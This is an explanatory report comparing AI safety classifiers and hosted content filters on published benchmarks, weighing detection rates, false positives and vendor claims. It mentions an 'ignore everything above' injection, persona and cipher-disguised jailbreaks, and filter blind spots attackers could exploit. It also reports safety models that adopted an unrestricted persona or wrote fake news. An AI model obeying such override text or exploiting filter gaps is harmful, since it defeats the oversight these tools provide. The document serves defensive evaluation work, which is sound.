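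| AprielGuard (ServiceNow) | Apriel 1.5 | 8 billion | Separate labels for harm and for attack |

All five models can check both prompts and answers. ShieldGemma has the narrowest list of harms, covering sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment. NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard V2, another safety model, has 8 billion parameters and is associated with Aegis 2.0, a dataset NVIDIA researchers built for training such models.

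Granite Guardian is more flexible. IBM supplies ready-made criteria, including one for jailbreak attempts, and lets operators write their own. The model can give a quick score or write out its reasoning first. *AprielGuard* (2025), ServiceNow's report on its own model, notes as a drawback that Granite Guardian checks one category per run. Checking several risks therefore takes several runs. NVIDIA's page on an earlier version, *Granite Guardian 3.0 8B*, lists the training data as human annotations and synthetic examples informed by IBM's own attack testing.

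Qwen3Guard has the best-documented training data of the group. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, describe more than 1.19 million examples, of which 41% are prompts and 59% are answers. The team paired dangerous questions with harmless ones of similar wording, so that the model would not learn to treat a phrase like "how to make" as a warning sign. Safety-trained models rarely wrote the unsafe answers the team needed, so it generated those with base models. Several Qwen models then voted on the labels, which matched a small human-labelled set with an F1 score above 0.9. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items that really are harmful, with recall, which is another name for the detection rate:

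F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*AprielGuard* classifies harm and attacks separately. An instruction to ignore everything above and reply with "Hello" is a harmless attack, and a plain request for bomb-making instructions is harmful but not an attack. However, the two labels are strongly correlated in the training set of about 328,000 synthetic examples, where about 77% of attack examples are also unsafe, compared with 25% of non-attack examples. A model trained on these data could learn to treat the style of an attack as evidence of harm.

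Several of these models are more than a year old but remain in use. Meta's documentation page *Llama Prompt Guard 2* still listed Llama Guard 4 in August 2026. Granite Guardian is newer, and the model directory LLM Reference dates version 4.1 to 29 April 2026. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for safety models, includes YuFeng-XGuard, a 2026 model with versions of 0.6 and 8 billion parameters.

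### Small classifiers that look for attacks

Meta's Prompt Guard 2 has a narrower task than Llama Guard. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* explains that the model labels a prompt "malicious" if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the request is harmful or the attack is likely to work. By that definition, a plain request for help with a crime is "benign", so Prompt Guard has to be used with a filter for harmful content. It can check documents given to a model as well as the user's message, but it doesn't check the model's answers.

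Prompt Guard is an encoder, a language model that reads a whole passage and scores it instead of writing text. The larger version has 86 million parameters in its main network and the smaller one has 22 million. Meta trained them on public collections of harmless prompts, jailbreaks and prompt injections, along with its own synthetic injections and attacks collected while testing earlier versions. Meta also added a penalty during training to discourage overconfidence on the harmless examples.

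Someone has to set a threshold to turn the encoder's score into a label, and the choice strongly affects how many attacks the model detects. Meta reports that AUC, the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt, rose only from 0.987 for the first Prompt Guard to 0.998 for the 86M version of Prompt Guard 2. But with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the detection rate rose from 21.2% to 97.5%. Although the first model ranked most prompts correctly, it scored some harmless prompts so high that a threshold this strict missed most attacks.

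Even a 1% false positive rate can overwhelm an operator with false alerts when attacks are rare. Suppose 1,000 of every million prompts are attacks. At Meta's reported rates, the filter would flag 975 attacks and 9,990 harmless prompts, so about 9% of its alerts would be correct.

Prompt Guard reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so Meta recommends splitting longer text into segments and checking them in parallel. Longer inputs are therefore more likely to trigger a false alarm. If each harmless segment had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a document with 20 segments would have an 18% chance of at least one.

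Thresholds may also work poorly on new data. NeuralTrust's *Prompt Guard OSS Small* (2026), the model card for an unrelated encoder with a similar name, lists 0.99 accuracy on the developer's own test data, but the model flagged 33.9%, 36.9% and 83.4% of harmless prompts on three outside datasets. NeuralTrust advises operators to reset the threshold using examples from their own traffic.

### Models that read the operator's policy

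OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard applies a policy written by the operator instead of a standard list of harms. The model takes the policy along with a user message, an answer or a whole conversation, and reasons about how the policy applies before giving a verdict. In one implementation, documented in Mozilla.ai's *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the policy becomes the system message and the reply ends with either "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". The operator can change what the filter blocks by editing the policy, without retraining the model.

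The two versions of gpt-oss-safeguard, 20b and 120b, are fine-tuned from OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models and based on an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* reports that OpenAI trained this tool by reinforcement learning on tasks that involved labeling text under a policy.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) tested the models with several policies at once and counted a case as correct only if every label was right. The 120b version was correct in 46.3% of cases and the 20b version in 43.6%, compared with about 32% for the original gpt-oss models. Accuracy on each policy can be much higher than these scores. For example, a model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven policies would get all seven right in only about 48% of cases if its errors were independent. OpenAI does not say how many policies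 it used, so the accuracy on a single policy is unknown.

Reading a policy every time also takes more computing power than running a small classifier. Internally, OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide which content Safety Reasoner should examine. This saves money, but an attack that those classifiers miss may never reach Safety Reasoner. OpenAI also says that a dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

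### Hosted filters

Google Model Armor, Amazon Bedrock Guardrails and Azure Prompt Shields run on their providers' servers. The customer's software sends text to the service, which returns a verdict. The customer's software can then act on the verdict, or the provider can block the text automatically. Model Armor and Bedrock Guardrails can check both prompts and answers, and customers can adjust how strict they are. Prompt Shields checks for attacks in a user's prompt and accompanying documents, so its role is closer to Prompt Guard's than to Llama Guard's.

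A hosted filter is easy to add, but customers cannot inspect its weights or retrain it, and the provider can update it between tests. *AprielGuard* argues that online moderation services, including Microsoft's Azure Content Safety, often rely on fixed policies, offer little customisation and fail to distinguish risks posed by the user from those posed by the model. ServiceNow has an interest in this argument because it offers an alternative that customers can run themselves.

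### One harmless question under different rules

Someone might ask a pharmacy's chatbot, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" This is an ordinary question, but Llama Guard's S6 category covers answers that contain specialised medical advice, so Llama Guard might not assign a high probability to either "safe" or "unsafe".

An operator with access to the model's probabilities can turn that uncertainty into a score:

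score = P("unsafe") / (P("unsafe") + P("safe"))

If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.38 and "safe" 0.57, the score is 0.40. The table illustrates how the verdict could change with the settings. Its verdicts do not come from a test.

| Filter and settings | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, all categories, threshold 0.5 | Safe |
| Llama Guard 4, all categories, threshold 0.3 | Unsafe (S6) |
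| Llama Guard 4, S6 removed from the list, threshold 0.3 | Safe |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, policy forbids questions about a user's own medicines | Violation |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, same policy with an exception where a pharmacist reviews the answers | Safe |

Lowering the threshold makes Llama Guard stricter in every category, so it would also flag more borderline questions about crime or elections. Removing S6 is more precise, but it would let through dangerous medical questions too. Only the written policy can make an exception for this particular service. Operators may not always be able to set a threshold. For example, the software Mozilla.ai describes in *llama guard* returns a label without a score.

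Models also make errors when applying written policies, because they have to work out how the rules interact. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 conversations and 3,000 policies of about 21 rules each. Models had to name exactly the rules that a conversation broke. GPT-5.5, the best of 15 models, succeeded in 54.0% of cases when it could judge each rule separately, 35.3% when the policies included exceptions and conditions, and 12.9% when they also used unfamiliar, invented concepts. An operator often needs only a correct decision to block or allow, which is easier, but the decline suggests that policies with fewer exceptions are safer to automate.

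### Graded labels

Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", for text that some operators would block and others would allow. Operators set how strict the filter is by choosing whether to treat this label as unsafe or safe, instead of setting a threshold on a score.

Human annotators had marked few examples as controversial, so Zhao and colleagues created the label from disagreement between models. They split the training data in half and trained two models on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe ones, so that one was more permissive than the other. Each pair then labelled the half it had not seen, and the examples the two models disagreed on became "controversial". The label therefore marks text near the boundary between two versions of Qwen's own policy, not necessarily the issues people disagree on most.

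Whether strict or loose mode scores better depends on the policy behind the test's labels. On prompts from Aegis, which has a strict policy, the 8-billion-parameter model had an F1 score of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's more permissive moderation dataset, it scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode.

In the vendor's headline comparison, Zhao and colleagues report an average F1 of 90.0 for Qwen3Guard on seven sets of English prompts, ahead of 87.0 for the best competitor, PolyGuard. But they chose the better mode for each set after seeing the results. In a single mode throughout, Qwen3Guard would have averaged 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose), slightly below PolyGuard. Real operators would probably also choose the mode that fits their policy, but the competing models had no such choice in the comparison. For English answers the problem hardly matters, since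 strict mode alone averages 83.6 and the best competitor 79.9.

### Checking an answer while the model writes it

Most guards judge finished text. If a chatbot displays its answer word by word, the user may read the harmful part before the guard runs. The operator can either hold back the answer until the check is complete, which makes the user wait, or check the answer repeatedly as the chatbot writes it.

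Checking an answer repeatedly as it is generated takes a lot of computation. A guard that reprocesses the answer so far after every 32 tokens makes 30 checks on a 960-token answer and processes 32 + 64 + … + 960 = 14,880 tokens, 15.5 times the answer's length. Stream Qwen3Guard avoids this by updating its classification with each new token, without processing the earlier ones again. It adds two small classifiers to the last layer of a Qwen3 model, one for the prompt and one for the answer.

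Training the model required labels for individual tokens, but the team had labels only for whole answers. To find where an answer became unsafe, they cut it off at each token and had several models continue it. They marked a token as unsafe if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a separate judge found the text up to that token unsafe by itself. The second condition matters because models can continue a harmless opening in a harmful way.

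The filter flags an answer only after two tokens in a row look unsafe or controversial, so a single odd word does not stop the answer. In about 86% of 813 human-labeled answers, the first flag fell in the sentence where people thought the problem began. In about 67% of answers that included a model's reasoning, the filter caught the problem within the first 128 tokens. It was on average about two points less accurate than the version that reads complete text, because an early phrase can be ambiguous until the rest of the sentence appears.

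A filter that reads a complete answer may still lack the context to judge it. Wang and colleagues distinguish between filters that examine tokens, filters that examine whole prompts or answers, and filters that examine whole conversations. It may take a filter of the last kind to catch a user who spreads a harmful request over several harmless-looking messages.

### Weaknesses from the base model

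Most safety models are fine-tuned language models, so they can share the limitations of the models they came from. Meta warns that gaps in Llama 4's training data may limit Llama Guard's common sense, knowledge of other languages and coverage of the policy. Judging content in categories such as defamation and election misinformation may also require current facts that the filter does not have.

Meta built the 86M version of Prompt Guard 2 on a multilingual encoder, and its AUC was almost the same in other languages (0.995) as in English (0.998). The 22M version uses a smaller encoder that had no multilingual version, and its AUC was 0.995 in English but only 0.942 in the multilingual test.

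A filter built on the same base model as the chatbot it protects could also miss the attacks that fool the chatbot. Qwen3Guard was built from Qwen3 models, and other Qwen models produced many of its training labels, so it may add less protection to a Qwen chatbot than expected from its detection rate.

Fine-tuning can also worsen a weakness in the base model. A filter has to follow its operator's policy even when the text it is judging contains instructions. OpenAI ran a related test, in which a user message tried to make the model say a phrase that the system message allowed only under a secret condition. The 120b version of gpt-oss-safeguard resisted in 72.8% of cases, compared with 78.0% for the original gpt-oss model. The 20b versions resisted in 51.2% and 63.9% of cases, respectively. OpenAI does not know why the safety models tended to do worse. The test used the models as chatbots,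 so it does not show how often hidden instructions would change a filter's verdict, but it gives operators a reason to check.

### What vendors claim about attacks

Vendors often acknowledge that attackers may get past their filters, but they publish little evidence about how often this happens.

| Model | Vendor's claim about attacks | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | May be open to attacks that bypass it | In-house test with no separate results for attacks |
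| Prompt Guard 2 | Detects common attacks; attackers may adapt | Private jailbreak test; AgentDojo |
| Qwen3Guard | Robust on standard benchmarks; targeted attacks may work | Fixed test sets |
| Granite Guardian | Detects jailbreak attempts | Ranking on GuardBench |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Jailbreak resistance matters less because its recommended uses are internal | Fixed jailbreaks sent to it as a chatbot |

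In Meta's in-house test, Llama Guard 4 had a detection rate of 69% and a false positive rate of 11% on English answers. These figures are modest for a product's own documentation, which makes them more believable, but they do not measure how the model handles disguised requests. Meta left out competing models because they follow different policies, which is a fair objection to a simple ranking but leaves customers without a comparison.

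The evidence for Prompt Guard 2 is more directly about attacks. Meta built its private benchmark from datasets that it had not used for training, so the 97.5% detection rate is some evidence that the model recognises new examples, though outsiders cannot check how much those examples differed from the training data. AgentDojo tests prompt injection, although Meta also cites it as evidence of excellent jailbreak detection. In that test, the 86M model prevented 81.2% of attacks while reducing usefulness by 3%.

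IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* advertises that Granite Guardian models hold six of the top ten places on GuardBench, a leaderboard covering risks that include harmful content and jailbreaks. These models are related, so their rankings are not independent evidence, and a ranking that combines several risks can hide a weak result on jailbreaks.

Qwen3Guard's near-perfect scores on some prompt sets also need careful interpretation. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 99.5 in strict mode on SimpleSafetyTests, but that set contains only harmful prompts, so a filter that blocked everything would score 100.

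OpenAI's jailbreak results measure how often gpt-oss-safeguard avoids giving unsafe answers, not how well it filters text. When the company sent it known jailbreaks, the 120b version avoided unsafe answers at least 98.2% of the time in every category, and the 20b version at least 91.6%. The model could do well on this test and still often label harmful text as safe when used as a filter.

Meta, OpenAI, and Zhao and colleagues do not report how often a dynamic attack aimed at the filter itself succeeds. Their warnings about adaptive or targeted attacks are therefore more informative about that risk than their scores.

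## Which vendor safety models block the most in fixed tests?

Qwen3Guard-8B has the highest detection rate on plainly harmful prompts in several published tests. IBM's Granite Guardian is usually close behind, and Meta's Llama Guard models are well below. The ranking depends on the kind of prompt and on what the testers think a filter should flag.

### Ten models on 1,445 prompts

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten openly available safety models on English prompts. By the paper's category counts, 935 of the 1,445 prompts were harmful. These were 401 jailbreak prompts collected from the web, 299 from a second jailbreak collection, 100 plain requests from JailbreakBench and 135 new prompts that Young wrote. According to *AprielGuard*, the second collection took its jailbreaks from the first, so the two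 may overlap. The 510 harmless prompts came mostly from OpenAssistant, a collection of ordinary conversations.

| Model | Harmful prompts judged correctly | Harmless prompts judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B (Alibaba) | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| WildGuard-7B (Allen AI) | 78.0% | 91.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B (IBM) | 77.1% | 88.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B (Meta) | 57.6% | 64.1% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B (IBM) | 49.9% | 65.7% |
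| ShieldGemma 2B (Google) | 44.9% | 94.3% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B (NVIDIA) | 44.8% | 89.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B (Google) | 32.2% | 95.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 21.8% | 97.3% |
| LlamaGuard-7B (community version) | 4.5% | 99.4% |

A model can reach a high detection rate by flagging many prompts, whether or not they are harmful. Llama Guard 3 1B has the fourth-highest detection rate on harmful prompts, but it also wrongly flagged 36% of the harmless ones. Subtracting this error rate from the detection rate gives a rough measure of how well a model tells the two apart. A model that flagged prompts at random would score zero. Qwen3Guard scores 73 points, Llama Guard 3 1B scores 22 and Llama Guard 3 8B scores 19. The two Llama Guard models are much closer on this measure than on detection rate.

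Llama Guard 3 8B did badly mainly because 700 of Young's 935 harmful prompts were jailbreaks of a kind it often misses. *AprielGuard* reports that Llama Guard 3 8B caught only 27% of jailbreaks from the web collection that Young used, but 99% of the prompts in SimpleSafetyTests, which are short and plainly harmful. Some of the jailbreaks set up a persona or cancel earlier instructions without asking for anything harmful, and Llama Guard has no category for that.

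### The drop on newly written prompts

Young also found that all nine models compared did worse on the 145 new prompts than on the 1,300 from public collections. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 33.8%. Young suggests that the models had overfitted to public benchmarks or seen them in training, but acknowledges that the data cannot prove this.

However, the two sets differ in their mix of prompts: by the category counts, the public set has 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, while the new set has 135 harmful and 10 harmless. A model that rarely flags anything gets most harmless prompts right, so its accuracy falls when a smaller share of the prompts are harmless. If Llama Guard 3 8B kept the same accuracy on each type of prompt, its overall accuracy would still fall from about 51% to 27%. Its published scores are 51.1% on the public set and 24.8% on the new one.

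A fairer comparison uses the harmful prompts alone. Qwen3Guard was right on about 767 of all 935 harmful prompts and on 49 of the 145 new prompts. Up to 10 of those 49 may have been harmless, so it caught between 39 and 49 of the 135 new harmful prompts, and between 718 and 728 of the 800 public ones. The same calculation for the other models gives these ranges:

| Model | Published accuracy, public to new | Harmful only, public | Harmful only, new |
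|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% to 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% to 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% to 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% to 27.6% | 48–49% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 64.8% to 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% to 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% to 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
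| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% to 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% to 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard's drop is almost as large after the correction, and WildGuard and Granite Guardian 3.3 still lose more than 30 points. Llama Guard 3 8B stays near 20%, so its published fall of 26 points came almost entirely from the mix of prompts. The models that caught the most new prompts, Llama Guard 3 1B and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, also made the most mistakes on harmless ones. Young recommends considering these two where new attacks are likely, but neither separates harmful from harmless prompts well in this test.

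#### Are the new prompts harmful?

Much of the remaining drop depends on the labels. A question about which household chemicals should never be mixed and a bereaved customer's plea for a late refund are both labeled harmful in the new set, though most operators would want a filter to pass them. Without the 30 prompts in the three most doubtful categories (boundary cases, social pressure and mental health), 105 remain. Qwen3Guard caught at most 49 of these, or 47%, which is still far below 90%.

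The 75 prompts that present a request as research or business matter most. Some ask how criminals operate, and others ask how an organisation would detect them. The 28 business prompts had a combined error rate of 96.8%, which fits 8 correct verdicts out of 252 from nine models. Young says Llama Guard 3 1B caught a quarter of these prompts, or 7, so the other eight models together caught one. Either those eight models share a serious blind spot or the label is stricter than the policies they were trained on.

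Young reports that annotators agreed closely on the new labels (Cohen's kappa of 0.89). But Young, the paper's only author, also wrote the prompts and does not say who the annotators were or how many took part. Close agreement shows only that they applied a definition of harm consistently, and a vendor may reasonably use a different one.

#### Prompt formats and unreadable verdicts

Young gave each model a system prompt designed to elicit a verdict, which may differ from the template its vendor used in training. To test the effect of wording, Young ran five of the models with seven templates each. Qwen3Guard's overall accuracy varied by 1.0 point, while ShieldGemma 2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% and was highest with a template meant for another vendor's model. Llama Guard 3 8B was not among the five, so its sensitivity to the template is unknown.

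A program then searched each output for a verdict and apparently counted the output as wrong when it found none. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B was marked wrong on about 50% of harmful prompts, but according to Young's error analysis it let only 12.5% through. Most likely, the other 38% or so had no readable verdict. If so, the model flagged about 80% of the harmful prompts that did have one, close to the 79% that *AprielGuard* reports for it on the web jailbreaks. Its low rank may therefore be due more to the test software than to the model.

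Young does not explain how the program treated Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", so that label could have caused a similar problem. On the web jailbreaks, *AprielGuard* lists a detection rate for Qwen3Guard of 85% when the label counts as unsafe and 67% when it counts as safe. Young's result of about 90% on public prompts better fits counting the label as unsafe, so a misread label probably doesn't explain the drop.

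### Safety models that answered the prompt

Young found that Nemotron Safety Guard replied to the prompt instead of classifying it in 13.6% of its responses, and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B did so in 11.1%. Granite Guardian once wrote a sample fake news article, and Nemotron once adopted the unrestricted persona that the prompt described. Young found these cases with an automatic search for long, conversational outputs and checked only a sample by hand.

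Young regards this as worse than an ordinary miss because the filter itself produces harmful text. In most products, though, users never see the filter's output, because the software looks for a label and discards the rest. The practical danger is that software that blocks only on the word "unsafe" will let a prompt through if the filter replies to it without giving a label. An operator can avoid this by treating any unreadable verdict as a block, though this causes more refusals. Using the vendor's own template might also make such replies rarer, but Young's study does not establish whether it would.

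### Harmful requests and attack wording

*AprielGuard* scored harm detection on about 44,700 examples and, separately, attack detection on about 18,100. Each cell gives the detection rate followed by the false positive rate.

| Model | Harmful content | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict mode | 94%; 18% | 41%; 0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 90%; 15% | 81%; 12% |
| AprielGuard 8B | 89%; 11% | 92%; 11% |
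| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 86%; 14% | 44%; 1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 68%; 5% | 37%; 4% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 67%; 6% | 48%; 6% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 52%; 7% | 24%; 6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 2%; 2% | 77%; 17% |

The ranking on harmful content broadly agrees with Young's, with Qwen3Guard first, Granite Guardian close behind, and Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma 9B lower. On attacks, Qwen3Guard falls below Granite Guardian and even Llama Guard 4. Some of these attacks contain no harmful request, so a filter designed to detect harm has no basis for flagging them. Prompt Guard 2, which is designed to detect only attacks, does well on attacks and poorly on harmful content.

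Qwen3Guard's 41% also combines very different results. It caught 85% of the web jailbreaks but almost nothing in two collections of conversations, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. It may have judged the chatbot's answers there instead of the users' prompts, in which case a safe answer to an attack would have counted as a miss. ServiceNow's own model, which leads on attacks, was trained on data that distinguish harm from attacks in the same way as the test.

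Wu and colleagues used 1,993 English and Chinese prompts for TRACE. PolyGuard-8B, a multilingual model from Carnegie Mellon and Allen AI researchers, had the highest F1 score on the prompts (91.2), followed by Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B (88.4). Llama Guard 3 8B scored 73.1 and Llama Guard 4 scored 66.5. YuFeng-XGuard-8B, also from Alibaba, had the highest scores on answers (86.1) and on the written reasoning that precedes an answer (84.3). Most models were worse at judging reasoning, and Qwen3Guard-8B, for example, fell to 75.7.

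The ranking reversed in the part of TRACE where a code or cipher disguises the prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B led with 55.0, while PolyGuard-8B scored 4.6 and WildGuard 0. Llama Guard's lead means little, though, because many of the labels may be wrong. Both sizes of ShieldGemma scored exactly 47.3, which suggests that they flagged every prompt. Flagging everything gives that score if about 31% of the prompts are labeled "unsafe". But all the prompts in this part were disguised attacks, so the three language models that supplied the labels may also have failed to decode many of them.

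ShieldGemma's results can depend heavily on the test set-up. Wu and colleagues found that it blocked far too many harmless prompts, whereas Young and *AprielGuard* found that it let too many harmful ones through. Results for model size also conflict. In Young's test, the smaller versions of ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 had higher overall accuracy than the larger ones, but in TRACE the larger versions did clearly better. Because ShieldGemma is so sensitive to its template, the evidence for Young's suggestion that small models generalise better is weak.

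### Specialised policies and hosted filters

Young left out hosted filters because their terms of service restrict this kind of testing. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) included several. Its benchmark, which is unrelated to the PolyGuard model, draws over 1,000 rules from more than 150 policy documents in fields such as finance, law and education. For each rule, uncensored models wrote examples that break it and harmless ones on the same topic. The table shows detection rates in three of the fields.

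| Filter | Private messaging | Finance | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 85.1% | 77.1% | 86.2% |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 81.6% | 86.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 54.8% | 60.6% | 75.9% |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails (hosted) | 27.9% | 53.0% | 79.7% |
| OpenAI's newer moderation service (hosted) | 14.7% | 9.1% | 46.9% |
| Azure Content Safety (hosted) | 12.7% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 2.6% | 0.0% | 40.0% |

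A score of zero on finance may mean only that a filter's policy doesn't cover insider trading. ShieldGemma's four categories, for example, don't include financial misconduct. These results are useful to a bank choosing a filter, but they don't show that Azure's service is bad at catching the content it was built to catch. Also, most of the prompts in this table are breaches of rules, not jailbreaks.

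In some fields, high detection came with many false positives. Kang and colleagues report detection rates and F1 scores, which together allow an estimate of false positives if each field has equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. On that assumption, Granite Guardian 3B wrongly flagged about 4% of the harmless finance examples but 48% of the harmless messages. Newer versions were not always better. On rules drawn from the EU's AI Act, Llama Guard 2 detected 53.4% of violations and Llama Guard 4 only 3.8%.

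SafePyramid, a benchmark from Zhang and colleagues, is less directly related to jailbreaks. It tests whether models can name every rule a conversation breaks, and it leaves out fixed-category models such as Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard. The 120b version of gpt-oss-safeguard named exactly the right rules in 38.6% of cases with simple policies, but in only 2.0% when the policies had exceptions and conditions. Its score on these more complex policies rose to 42.3% when it judged one rule at a time, with the relevant context already arranged. Such a policy has about 29 rules, so this method requires many more calls to the model.

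### Comparisons that include 2026 models

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers, including general-purpose models prompted to judge each text. The test of harmful requests without a jailbreak used 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless prompts and left out borderline cases. Qwen3Guard-8B in strict mode came first, detecting 94.9% of the harmful prompts with no false positives. OpenAI's general-purpose model gpt-oss-120b detected 93.5%, which was not a statistically significant difference, and Granite Guardian 3.3 8B detected 93.1%. Qwen3Guard took 0.19 seconds per prompt and gpt-oss-120b took 0.72.

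Each specialised filter ran only on its main task, so neither Qwen3Guard nor Granite Guardian has a jailbreak score. The jailbreak test compared five dedicated attack detectors with general models. Lakera Guard, a hosted filter, detected 95.3% of harmful jailbreak prompts but flagged 81.9% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. GPT-5.4 detected 86.4% of the harmful prompts and flagged 12.5% of the harmless ones. All five detectors had average false positive rates above 25%, although Prompt Guard 2 exceeded 25% only because of one dataset whose harmless prompts were all variations on a single sentence.

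Whether those flags are mistakes depends on the operator's purpose. Waibl and colleagues label a harmless question in a jailbreak template as harmless, while *AprielGuard* counts it as an attack. Lakera's result could look excellent under one rule and unusable under the other. A company that only wants to stop harmful answers should prefer the first rule, but one that also wants to find users probing its chatbot might choose the second.

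Dedicated detectors did much better than general models on prompt injection. PIGuard caught 92.1% of injections with 0.3% false positives, while no general model caught more than 69.2%. The comparison may understate how well general models can detect injections, because their instructions were to look for harm, not injected commands.

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) tested 35 open safety models on 19 groups of benchmarks. The table gives F1 scores on prompts from the general safety dataset Aegis 2.0 and detection rates on attack prompts from S-Eval.

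| Model | Aegis 2.0 prompts (F1) | S-Eval attacks (detected) |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, 4B | 86 | 65% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 86 | 68% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 85 | 95% |
| SingGuard-2B | 84 | 63% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 71 | 45% |

The newer models do no better than Qwen3Guard on Aegis. YuFeng-XGuard has a large lead on S-Eval, but it may have been trained on similar prompts. Several of the researchers who created S-Eval also worked on YuFeng-XGuard, and even its 0.6-billion-parameter version reached 95%. Training on similar prompts doesn't guarantee a high score, though. Octopus was trained on S-Eval data but came only eleventh of 18 on the prompts in TRACE, which also takes its harmful prompts from S-Eval.

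Scores on test sets with few harmless prompts can be misleading, because a model can score well by flagging nearly everything. On the XSafety benchmark, Oblakov and colleagues found three models that scored 96.0, 73.0 and 71.7 while wrongly flagging at least 97.5% of harmless prompts. The best score among the 31 models that did not flag nearly everything was 67.5. Seven of the 19 benchmark groups, such as SimpleSafetyTests, contain no harmless prompts.

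Some providers run a filter on their hosted chat models. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), such filters blocked every attack prompt sent to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 before the models could answer. The other models' average safety scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, where 1 means that a model always refused. The result shows that these filters detect the benchmark's prompts, but not how many legitimate requests they block, because the score gives no credit for answering harmless questions.

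### Who built the tests

| Test | Builder | Builder's own model in the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Young | A researcher at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas | None |
| *AprielGuard* | ServiceNow | AprielGuard, first on attacks |
| Wu and colleagues | KAUST, a Saudi university, and the oil company Aramco | None |
| Kang and colleagues | Three universities and the company Virtue AI | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | ByteDance and the University of Melbourne | Doubao, fifth of ten general models |
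| Waibl and colleagues | Graz University of Technology, a research programme and the French AI safety centre CeSIA | None |
| Oblakov and colleagues | HiveTraceLab | HiveTraceGuard-Pro, third of 35 |

A vendor can influence a ranking without dishonesty, just by testing what its product was designed for. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's developers published two checks of their own results, which few vendors do. Three of the 19 benchmark groups came from their team, and without those groups their model falls from third place to fifth. The model also detected 99.9% of prompts in one Russian attack set, but at least 27.1% of that set overlapped with its training data.

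Independent testers can introduce bias too. In an early run of *BELLS-O*, a small Mistral model had a detection rate of about 97%, far above the rest. An uncensored Mistral model had written some of the harmful prompts. After a model from outside the comparison reworded them, the small model's rate fell to 94%, and the other systems' rates changed little. Waibl and colleagues think the small model had recognised the style of a related model.

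### From test scores to real traffic

About two-thirds of Young's prompts are harmful, but in ordinary use the share may be tiny. If p is the share of prompts that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful is

p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Take the same mix as in the Prompt Guard example, with 1,000 harmful prompts in a million. At Qwen3Guard's rates in Young's test, 82% detection and 8.8% false positives, the filter would do this:

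| | Number of prompts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 820 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 87,912 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 88,732 |

Only 820 of the 88,732 flagged prompts, or 0.9%, would be harmful. In Young's test, the same detection and false positive rates mean that about 94% of flagged prompts were harmful. A stricter or more lenient filter wouldn't necessarily change the 0.9% figure much. Llama Guard 3 8B has a detection rate of 21.8% and a false positive rate of 2.7%. It would flag far fewer harmless prompts, about 27,000, but would catch only 218 harmful ones, so 0.8% of its flags would be correct.

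At a detection rate of 82%, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.08% for half the flags to be correct. None of these tests can confirm a rate that low. *BELLS-O* found no false positives for Qwen3Guard on 300 harmless prompts, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. Ruling out a rate above 0.08% with 95% confidence would require a random sample of more than 3,600 harmless prompts with none flagged.

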